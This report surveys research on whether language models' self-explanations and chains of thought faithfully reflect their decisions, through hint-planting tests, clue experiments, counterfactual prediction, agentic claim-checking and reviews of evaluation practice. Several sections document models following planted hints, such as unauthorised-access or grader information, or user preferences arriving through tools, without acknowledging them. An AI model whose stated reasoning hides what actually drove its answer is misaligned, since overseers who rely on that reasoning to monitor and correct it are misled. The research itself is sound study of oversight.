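Researchers can test whether a diagnosis was responsible for a repair by applying only the part of the repair that follows from it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) did this after a language model had diagnosed a damaged copy and named one matrix, or table of weights, as the cause. The model's repair changed that matrix and 19 others. On 200 new problems, changing only the named matrix restored the copy almost to its original performance, while changing only the other 19 left it broken. Researchers could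 run the same comparison for a shortcut by retraining one copy of the model without the suspected feature and another without a feature that the explanation calls unimportant. If both improve equally, the explanation did not guide the repair.

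## Tests of the explanations that language models write about themselves

When a language model identifies one matrix as the cause of a fault, researchers can change that matrix and see whether the fault goes away. Most explanations that language models write of their own decisions are harder to check. For example, "I recommended refusal because the applicant's debts are high" does not refer to any particular part of the network. The model also generates that sentence word by word, just as it generates its answer. Developers know what a feature attribution measures because it comes from a fixed calculation on the model, but no such calculation connects a written reason to the decision.

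Language models learn to write fluently about almost anything, so their explanations of themselves are easy to read whether or not they are accurate. Many researchers still rely on these explanations, including chains of thought (CoT). *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used CoT also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

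Because a language model chooses each new word based partly on the text it has already written, a chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, but a reason given after the answer cannot.

Researchers can test a chain of thought by interfering with it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes, and that the effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the chain. A changed answer shows that the chain mattered, but other things may have mattered too. Suppose a lender's language model works through an applicant's debts and then recommends refusing the loan. Deleting the passage about debts might reverse the recommendation, even if the model was also influenced by an employee's note in the file that the chain never mentions.

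If a model writes its reason after its answer, deleting the reason does not change the answer. Researchers have to test such a reason by comparing it with how the model behaves on other inputs. They can also test a chain of thought this way.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether an explanation leaves out an influence on the model's answer by adding one themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models reasoning problems with a feature that pointed to a particular answer, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the correct options. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against the simple picture that the question affects the answer only through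 the chain of thought.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which their developers train to write long chains of thought, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint. Young later used the same six, with more explicit wording:

- an expert's opinion about the answer
- a claim that the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation
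- a visual pattern that marks the answer
- data attached to the question that includes an answer key
- information about what the automatic grader expects
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access

Young's experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Choose one of the wrong options at random and ask again, with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
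4. Calculate the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

Step 3 treats the hint as the cause of the new answer, but an answer can also change by chance. A model that guessed at random among four options would miss the hinted option the first time and choose it the second time in 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%, of cases. If its text then didn't mention the hint, the test would count this as a failure, even though the hint had no effect. Young's models answered 68% to 91% of the questions correctly without a hint, so they probably seldom guessed, but chance changes on the hardest questions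 may still have lowered the rates.

#### What counts as a mention

Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, one of the five text hints changed the answer. Two automatic judges decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. One, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, was told to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

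| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the attached data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

For the expert's opinion, the two judges differ by 43 percentage points on the same texts. A chain of thought may repeat the professor's opinion but justify the answer on other grounds. The phrase search accepts such a text, while a judge that checks whether the answer depends on the opinion may not. Young had no human labels to show which judge was right.

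The rates therefore depend on the judge as well as on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate can also vary between experiments. DeepSeek-R1's was 74.8%, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

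Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning, so the gap doesn't show that the models dropped the hint in particular.

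#### Mentioning too much

A text that named every hint as a reason would score 100% on this test, because the test ignores the cases in which the hint made no difference. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, include those cases. A second language model reads each chain of thought and judges whether the hint influenced the answer, and they score its judgments with

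G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of other cases correctly cleared)

If every text blames the hint, the second factor is zero and so is the score.

A model can also mention a hint more often because the hint influences it more. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested a method that increases mentions by adjusting a model's internal signals. It warns that the adjustment may simply make the model consider the hint more, which could worsen its reasoning. The paper therefore also reports how often the model used the hint and how often it did so without mentioning it.

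### Information that arrives through a tool

In most hint experiments, the hint is part of the question. A language model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results, and any of these could influence its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with publicly available weights on 5,100 prompts. One scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt revealed the user's political preference either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails. This material appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

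Gema and colleagues looked for more than a mention. They asked whether the chain of thought stated a *decision* to adapt the answer to the preference. Two rates describe the result:

- cue-following rate = share of answers that match the preference
- verbalised commitment rate = share of those answers whose chain of thought states the decision

If half the answers match the preference and 40% of those come with a stated decision, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30% of all answers match it without a stated decision.

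All 15 models stated the decision in their chains of thought less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed a related measure of this difference by at most 7 points. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but confirmed the main pattern.

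Some of the matches may be coincidences. Each scenario had two opposing sides, so an answer that took a side for unrelated reasons would match the preference about half the time. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched, depending on the condition. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But if preferences that arrive through a tool have less influence, more of their matches will be coincidences, and that alone will lower the rate of stated decisions. The result is still a reason for developers not to assume that rates from ordinary hint tests apply to agents.

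### Does a missing hint make the text uninformative?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks many hint tests are too easy to show much. A model can use a hint such as "the professor indicates the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in the chain of thought. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR (2025) therefore created 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some revealed the answer only after the model did a sum or solved a brainteaser.

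METR gave models clues to mathematics questions that each model had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without a chain of thought. METR found only three of these runs in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the main steps of the reasoning nor mentioned the clue.

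This standard is looser than in the hint experiments. In METR's example, the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. A chain of thought that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 passes, even if the model attributes the idea to a dream. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues. The result is therefore good evidence that chains of thought record a calculation the model couldn't do without them, but not that they correctly report where the information came from. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need to know the source, for instance if it was a colleague's note.

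METR also tested whether a reader could detect the use of a clue. It gave OpenAI's o3, a language model, the question and the chain of thought but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of the others as not using one. It detected about 99% even when the clue needed no written reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore be inaccurate about where an answer came from and still contain enough information for a reader to detect that the model used a clue.

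The usefulness of such a detector depends on how common the problem is. If 10 of 10,000 decisions relied on an improper clue, a detector with these rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 380 others. The unusual prompt METR used to make the models rely on the clues may also have made them mention the clues more often than they normally would.

#### Incomplete or inaccurate

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish inaccurate explanations from incomplete ones. A network does many calculations in parallel, and any readable account of them must leave some out. They tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the usual hint test.

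The researchers then applied other tests to the chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One test replaced the whole chain with three dots. Under the professor hint, this changed roughly 20–40% of one model's answers, but usually less than 20% of the other two models' answers. Another test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For some models, at least half of the chains that the researchers could examine contained a step that mattered to the answer. Some of the chains therefore did affect the answer, but a chain can do that and still leave out the hint, so these results don't show that the hint test was wrong about the omission.

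Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with Gemma 3 4B and below 50% with the other two models. For a hint in the attached data or in a pattern of black squares, generating more chains of thought made little difference.

The 90% figure shows that the model can produce a fuller explanation, but not that users will usually get one. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 texts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user who receives one text would see no mention of the hint most of the time.

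The disagreement is partly about what a chain of thought is meant to show. One that omits a hint is incomplete if it is meant only to show useful reasoning, but it misleads readers who take it as the full reason for the answer. The explanation "debt" misled the applicant in the same way, because there were two reasons, each sufficient for refusal. Developers' reports don't settle the question because, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of accuracy tests for chains of thought.

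### Predicting the model's other answers

The hint test checks for one planted influence. A broader test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the model will answer related questions. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, a form of the forward simulation used in experiments with people. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the original answer was right.

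Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help. They took cases from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and paired each with a similar real case that differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

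normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Accuracy here means the share of correct predictions. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or 27%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the share of correct predictions about the models' behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement achieved, was 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained some information about how the models behave.

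In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. This suggests that its choice depended on the victims' sex rather than the stated principle. Each model answered each case only once, so one changed answer could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less likely.

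A high score doesn't prove that an explanation describes how the model decided. Calling a case borderline, for example, could alert predictors that a small change might reverse the answer, but it wouldn't identify any cause. Good writing doesn't guarantee a high score either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model rewrote the most important evidence from a feature attribution as fluent prose, which barely helped a judge predict the explained model's answers. Quoting the relevant sentence in a fixed template helped much more.

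#### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to odd behaviour in ordinary use. The researchers collected responses to real users' prompts, picked out unexpected ones and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B claimed that a function in a short program, with inputs called "max" and "min", would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Because each version was repeated, this is good evidence that the names misled the model.

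They then tested whether explanation tools help someone predict the effect of such edits. None of three tools that read a model's internal activations led to better predictions than the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them as cause and effect.

The researchers also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, but only about as good as a stronger outside model that had read the conversation. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on data about a second model of the same size predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model predicted its own. Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that a model has special access to its own workings.

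Mayne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, because models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The two results could both be right, since Mayne and colleagues studied free-form explanations, mostly from larger models, while Karvonen and colleagues compared yes-or-no predictions after training. Mayne and colleagues' result may also have a simpler cause. A model that has learned to associate overtime with quitting will tend to predict that an employee who works overtime will leave, and to give overtime as the reason. Its explanation would then help predictors even if the model had no special access to its own workings.

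#### Training for better explanations

Hase and Potts rewarded a model for chains of thought that helped a second model predict the first model's answers. This raised the G-mean score by about 35 points on planted hints, but it raised the share of correct predictions on general questions by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. A developer who tested only hints that argued for an answer would greatly overestimate the progress.

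A model can also write the changed case itself, and a tester can run the model on it to see whether the answer changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models for the smallest change that would reverse an answer. The changes they proposed were either much larger than necessary or too small to reverse it. A refused loan applicant would learn little from being told that they would have been approved with no debts and ten times the income, and would be misled if told that owing $500 less would have been enough when it would not. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) ran similar checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so a good result on film reviews would be little reason to trust a model's explanations of loan decisions.

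### Same question, different reasons

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different explanation each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive evidence of accuracy. This applies to several of the experiments above, including the one in which GPT-5.2 answered each version of a moral dilemma once.

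Explanations that differ across reruns can all be accurate. If a model writes a new chain of thought each time, it may reach the same answer through different reasoning, and each text could accurately describe its own run. Differences are a stronger sign of error when the model is repeatedly asked to explain one answer it has already given. Each explanation might give part of the reason, but if they contradict each other, at least one is inaccurate.

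Rewording the prompt can have the same effect. Hase and Potts recount that, in 2019, Camburu and colleagues made models produce directly contradictory explanations by changing the prompt in ways that shouldn't have mattered. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested whether newer language models could tell if two database records describe the same thing, using a plain prompt, one that asked for a chain of thought and one with worked examples. The models' counterfactual explanations often disagreed for the same prediction. The prompt with worked examples produced the most accurate explanations, so developers may be able to improve explanations by choosing the prompt carefully.

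In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), researchers asked four models to rate how unpleasant they found their situation. The ratings fell after the models used a tool that appeared to improve the situation but did not change how it worked. Claude Opus 4.5's rating, for instance, fell from 4.00 to 2.55. The ratings describe a supposed state rather than the reasons for a decision, but they show that the surrounding words alone can change what a model writes about itself.

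These studies measure agreement across reruns and rewordings, not consistency between similar cases.

### Checking claims against the model

A language model can also write explanations of another model. It has no inside knowledge of that model, but researchers can run the model as often as they like to check the explanations. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark for testing such explanations. It uses Crafter, a game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The researchers trained three programs to play the game, one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters.

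The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a program, a situation in the game and a question, such as why the program made a pickaxe instead of a sword. Kim and colleagues call the accuracy of an explanation its faithfulness. To score it, an evaluating language model uses the explanation to make five predictions, each about what the program will do if one part of the situation changes. The score is the share of predictions that come true when the researchers run the program. The same language model also rates how informative and fluent the explanation is.

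| Explanation | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Agent with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Same agent, asked to reconsider its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Same agent, claims checked against the program | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The agent without checking wrote nearly perfect prose, but only 17% of the predictions drawn from it were correct. The raw tool outputs did slightly better but were much harder to read. Someone who judged the explanations by how informative and fluent they seemed would have preferred the agent's text, but would have learned very little about the program from it.

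In the last row, the agent splits its draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. Suppose the agent's draft includes the claim that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. The agent can remove the iron from the situation and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, the agent deletes or rewrites the claim. Asking the agent to reconsider its draft without running tests didn't help, so the improvement came from the tests. Faithfulness rose from 0.17 to 0.46 while informativeness stayed at 0.90, so the informativeness rating is a poor measure of accuracy.

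More than half of the predictions still failed after checking. The method also has an advantage because it checks claims the same way the benchmark does, by changing the situation and running the program. The agent without checking had the same tools but didn't have to test its claims with them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try giving this agent the same number of extra runs without aiming them at particular claims. They also didn't test human readers. Checking used about 38,700 tokens (units of text) per question, compared with 14,900 without it.

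The researchers also tried three familiar datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.5. The language model without tools scored highest, at 0.74, against 0.70 for the agent that checked its claims. The model without tools could predict the classifiers' behaviour from general knowledge, for example that high glucose goes with diabetes. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. The score without tools fell, to 0.60 in the paper's table and 0.68 in its text, while the score with checking stayed at about 0.7.

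## Reviews of published studies and interviews with practitioners

The experiments in the earlier sections tested explanations more thoroughly than most papers do. To find out what researchers usually do, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, recorded how several hundred papers evaluated their explanations. They searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", and found 606. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and work on other subjects, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. Those 312 papers evaluated their methods as follows:

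| Evaluation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 33% |
| Some quantitative test | 58% |
| A study with people | 22% |
| A study with experts in the model's field of use | about 5% |

A paper can appear in more than one of the last three rows. The final figure is the review's percentage of papers that included studies with people, multiplied by the 23% of those studies that used experts. It amounts to about 16 papers in seven years.

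"Examples only" usually means that a paper prints a few explanations that look reasonable, such as a heat map that marks the dog in a photograph of a dog. The researchers choose which examples to print, and a reader can judge only whether they are plausible. If a heat map looks wrong, the reader can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation method. Some of the papers without measurements offered mathematical proofs instead, and others argued that their models were readable and needed no test. Jacovi and Goldberg think somebody should verify that claim.

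The share of papers that gave only examples fell over the period, while the share with quantitative tests rose slightly and the share with studies of people stayed at around 20%. An earlier review by Nunes and Jannach, covering 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, found that only 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples. This suggests evaluation habits have improved, but part of the difference may come from the conferences that Nauta and colleagues chose, which are among the most selective in the field. Their sample also ends in 2020, so it provides little evidence about explanations written by today's language models.

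### Which criteria researchers measure

Nauta and colleagues sorted the evaluations by which of twelve properties they measured. Most papers with quantitative tests measured only one or two, and 73 papers measured exactly one.

A later review counted the tests themselves instead of the papers that use them. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that each proposed an automated test of explanations or a new version of one. They merged the tests into 41 kinds and sorted these by seven criteria. The table matches both lists to the four criteria used here:

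| Criterion | Properties in Nauta and colleagues | Criteria in Dembinsky and colleagues | Kinds of automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correctness; in part completeness (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers) | fidelity | 18 |
| Comprehensibility | compactness (size), covariate complexity (whether the features mean something to people), composition (presentation), context (fit to the user's needs) | parsimony | 5 |
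| Consistency | continuity | continuity | 6 |
| Traceability | none | none | 0 |
| Outside the four | coherence (plausibility), consistency (agreement across reruns and equivalent models), contrastivity (whether different outputs get different explanations), confidence (stated certainty), controllability (whether users can correct the explanation) | plausibility | 12 |
| | | consistency (agreement across reruns) | 2 |
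| | | coverage (whether every case gets an explanation) | 2 |
| | | efficiency | 1 |

Some tests count towards two criteria, so the last column adds up to more than 41.

Of the four criteria, researchers have invented the most tests for accuracy and none specifically for traceability. But a criterion with more tests isn't necessarily tested more often. In the papers that Nauta and colleagues read, the two properties measured most often were coherence (also called plausibility) and the part of completeness that concerns the model's outputs. Correctness was measured less often than either. About 60 papers compared explanations with what people expected to see, while about 30 drew deletion or insertion curves and five scrambled the model's weights.

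The count of 18 for accuracy is also generous. It includes the kind of test with the most publications (119), which compares explanations with a known answer. That answer can be a rule planted in artificial data or a region that a person marked in an image. Dembinsky and colleagues count this kind of test towards both fidelity and plausibility, but they warn that the human-marked versions tend to measure plausibility and that a method which always highlights the centre of the image can do well on them.

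#### Comprehensibility

Automated evaluations of comprehensibility usually measure the size of the explanation, and Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that did so. They left out studies with people, so their table can't show how often researchers test understanding directly. Nauta and colleagues included such studies. They list 24 papers that used forward simulation, which tests whether people can predict the model's output, and 27 that asked people to rate explanations for qualities such as usefulness or trust. Baer and colleagues' experiment suggests that people's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to their understanding.

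#### Traceability

The count for traceability is zero partly because Nauta and colleagues excluded measurements that use explanations to find out whether a model is biased or right for the wrong reasons. They excluded these because they study the model, not the explanation. For example, using a heat map to discover that a model relies on source tags in horse photographs doesn't count as evaluating the heat map.

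A few tests come close to debugging trials. Nauta and colleagues describe one in which a program stands in for the user and uses explanations to pick the better of two models. Both models do equally well on validation data, but one relies on a planted shortcut that the explanations should reveal. Dembinsky and colleagues list a kind of test called influence fidelity, for explanations that consist of examples, but cite only two publications for it. The count of zero shows that people who classify evaluations seldom include helping to find faults among the criteria for a good explanation, though it doesn't prove that debugging trials are rare.

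There is also a gap in the testing of explanations in ordinary language. By January 2025, when Dembinsky and colleagues last searched, researchers had applied only two of the 41 kinds of test to these explanations. The reviewers think 17 could be made to work.

### The same words for different tests

Reviewers have trouble finding these tests. Dembinsky and colleagues' database search returned 673 articles, of which only six ended up in the review. They found 317 of their 362 publications by following references from one paper to the next. The database search contributed so few partly because they designed it mainly to find earlier reviews. They chose that design because papers usually introduce a test alongside a new explanation method and have no common vocabulary for it, so a keyword search misses most of them. The same problem probably affected Nauta and colleagues, who searched only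 titles.

In spring 2025, 20 researchers met for a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss how to evaluate explanations. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented early results from his review of 160 publications. He had found nearly 250 proposed properties, many overlapping or synonymous. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, is the seminar's report.

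Using one name for different properties can mislead readers, and "fidelity" is the worst case. Suppose a lender trains a small decision tree to imitate its neural network, and the two agree on 95% of applicants. Nauta and colleagues call this figure fidelity and treat it as a measure of completeness. They say it doesn't measure correctness, because the tree may reach the same answers for other reasons. Rudin's COMPAS example supports them, since a model that used race could reproduce the scores of one that didn't. Dembinsky and colleagues also classify such agreement as fidelity, but they define fidelity as reflecting the model's true reasoning. A reader who sees "95% fidelity" in a product description can't tell which meaning applies.

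Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI uses "faithful" in yet another sense. At Dagstuhl, he defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. In his group's work, a language model writes such an argument and then answers separate questions about whether it accepts each fact and each step. If it does, Clark calls the explanation faithful. This check helps developers because, when the conclusion is wrong, they can look for the false fact or the bad step. But a model could accept every step of an argument for refusing a loan and still have refused it because of a colleague's note in the file. That explanation would be inaccurate by the definition used here.

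### When explanation methods disagree

A developer who applies two explanation methods to the same decision may get two different answers. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that methods can conflict over the same model and the same case. How serious the conflict looks depends on how one measures it. Suppose two methods explain one applicant's risk score:

| | Debt | Missed payments | Income | Age |
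|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Three simple measures compare the three largest attributions, ignoring their signs when ranking them:

- *Shared features*: both methods pick debt, missed payments and income, so they agree on 3 out of 3.
- *Same order*: only income has the same place in both rankings, so they agree on 1 out of 3.
- *Same sign*: they agree about the direction of debt and missed payments but not of income, so they agree on 2 out of 3.

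The perfect score on shared features is weak evidence of agreement here, because two random rankings of four features share three-quarters of their top three on average. With 30 features, the average is a tenth, so the same score would be much stronger evidence. Any report of agreement between methods should therefore give the figure expected by chance. The methods give different main reasons and contradict each other about income. The applicant would notice these differences first, but the score doesn't reflect them.

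The two methods may contradict each other about income without either being wrong, because they may use different baselines. If higher income lowers the risk and this applicant earns less than average, her income lowers her risk compared with having no income but raises it compared with earning the average. If both methods use the same baseline and are meant to measure the same thing, at least one of them is wrong about income.

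#### Agreement as evidence

Some researchers test a new explanation method by checking whether its explanations agree with those of established methods. Nauta and colleagues found ten papers that did this, usually treating the established methods' explanations as correct. They classify this as a test of coherence, because agreement shows only that the new method meets expectations.

Applicant 1's case shows why they are right to do so. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both attribute all of his risk to debt, while the Shapley values attribute nearly half of it to missed payments. A developer who went with the majority would leave out missed payments, the second reason the applicant was refused. The two gradient methods agree because both follow the larger of his two scores, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

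Running an accuracy test on each method may not resolve the dispute, since those tests also disagree. Testing the disputed point directly on the model is more useful. For applicant 1, the developer can set the debt score to zero, rerun the model and see that the risk is still high enough for a refusal.

Without such a check, a lender could compare explanations from several methods and send the least embarrassing one, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that the others existed. The lender could not do this if it had to choose the method before seeing its output.

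### Choosing criteria by use

Few automated tests have a set passing score, and Dembinsky and colleagues found no accepted way to combine several scores into one. They suggest deciding which criteria matter for the purpose, running more than one test for each, and comparing the results with those of random explanations. When in doubt, they would put fidelity first. They also warn against relying on a measure that the explanation method was built to optimise. For instance, many counterfactual methods search for the smallest change to the input, so they can be expected to score well on a measure of how small the change is.

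The Dagstuhl participants, who research AI and how people use computers, tied the criteria more closely to the purpose. They thought Liao and colleagues had paid too little attention to people in an existing list of criteria. Their own list has seven main criteria. Fidelity and stability correspond to accuracy and consistency in this report. Perceived understanding and actual understanding both fall under comprehensibility, and measuring them separately lets a study detect when people overestimate how much they understand. The other three are self-reported trust, appropriate reliance on the model, and how well the person and the model perform together.

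This is expert opinion, and the participants ran no experiments to support it. They worked through examples and proposed which criteria should count for each use:

| Use | Most relevant | Less relevant or optional |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | performance after the correction; stability, fidelity and understanding; whether an expert can act on the explanation | end users' satisfaction |
| Auditing a model | actual understanding, fidelity, stability, coverage, self-reported trust | reliance; joint performance |
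| Supporting a decision, such as which patient gets an intensive-care bed | joint performance, appropriate reliance | a separate test of understanding |

They would check fidelity and stability before involving any users, which avoids the problem in Lago and colleagues' mammography procedure, where plausibility is tested before fidelity. However, they define stability too strictly, by requiring similar explanations whenever two similar inputs get the same output. The lender's two applicants are a counterexample.

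#### Improving a model

The participants insist that a study of whether explanations help experts improve a model should include a second group of experts who correct the model without seeing explanations. Without this comparison, any improvement may be due to the experts' corrections alone.

They sketched such a study for a model that sorts images of tumours into five types and confuses types 2 and 3. Medical experts would see 20 images, about three of them misclassified, since more mistakes might destroy their trust in the model. Some would see only the model's answers, and others would also see a heat map, a similar earlier case or another kind of explanation. The researchers would then retrain the model on each group's corrections and compare the results on new images. This would directly test traceability, the criterion missing from both reviews. Because each expert would see only about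 three mistakes, the study would need many experts to detect anything but a large difference.

#### Supporting a decision

In the intensive-care example, a nurse first chooses a patient without help, then sees the model's ranking and may change the choice. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, and two others also see an explanation, either counterfactuals or attributions that compare the patients. The model would be right about 80% of the time. Recording the first choice lets researchers separate nurses who followed good advice from those who followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

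#### Auditing

The participants' advice on auditing is less convincing where it lists the auditor's trust in the system among the most important measures. An auditor who discovers that a hiring model uses a protected trait should trust it less. High trust is a good result only if the model deserves it, so the auditor's actual understanding is the better measure.

They are more persuasive about what explanations can't do for an auditor. Whether a lending model is fair depends partly on whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the lender never finds out because it didn't lend to them. An accurate explanation can show that the model refused someone because of debt, but it can't supply the repayment record needed to tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

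## Scorecards, official guidance and the law

Companies choosing between AI products may not have time for the experiments described so far, and some use checklists instead. *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025) has the checklist closest to the four criteria in this report. Four of its five criteria match them, and the fifth is how easy the explanation is to obtain.

Michael Novack wrote the scorecard as a product manager at Aiceberg, where he helped businesses add explainability to their AI systems. Aiceberg contributed it to the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. After moving to the company Cranium, Novack renamed the criteria so that their initials spell SCORE, as he explains in *Why “The AI Explained It” Isn't Good Enough*.

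| Scorecard | SCORE | Question | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Sound | Is this how the model made its decision? | accuracy |
| Comprehensibility | Readable | Can a non-technical expert understand it and act on it? | comprehensibility |
| Consistency | Consistent | Do similar decisions get similar explanations? | consistency |
| Optimization clarity | Optimize | Does it help engineers debug and improve the system? | traceability |
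| Accessibility | Easy | How much time, expertise and computing does it take? | none |

A system gets 1 to 5 points on each criterion, and its final score is the average. Novack rated four types of model, plus a language model with a monitor. The monitor compares each new output with stored earlier ones and presents the closest as the explanation. The last column below is not part of the scorecard:

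| | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Consistency | Optimization clarity | Accessibility | Average | Average without accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.75 |
| Neural networks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Transformers | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Language models | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Language models with a monitor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 4.25 |

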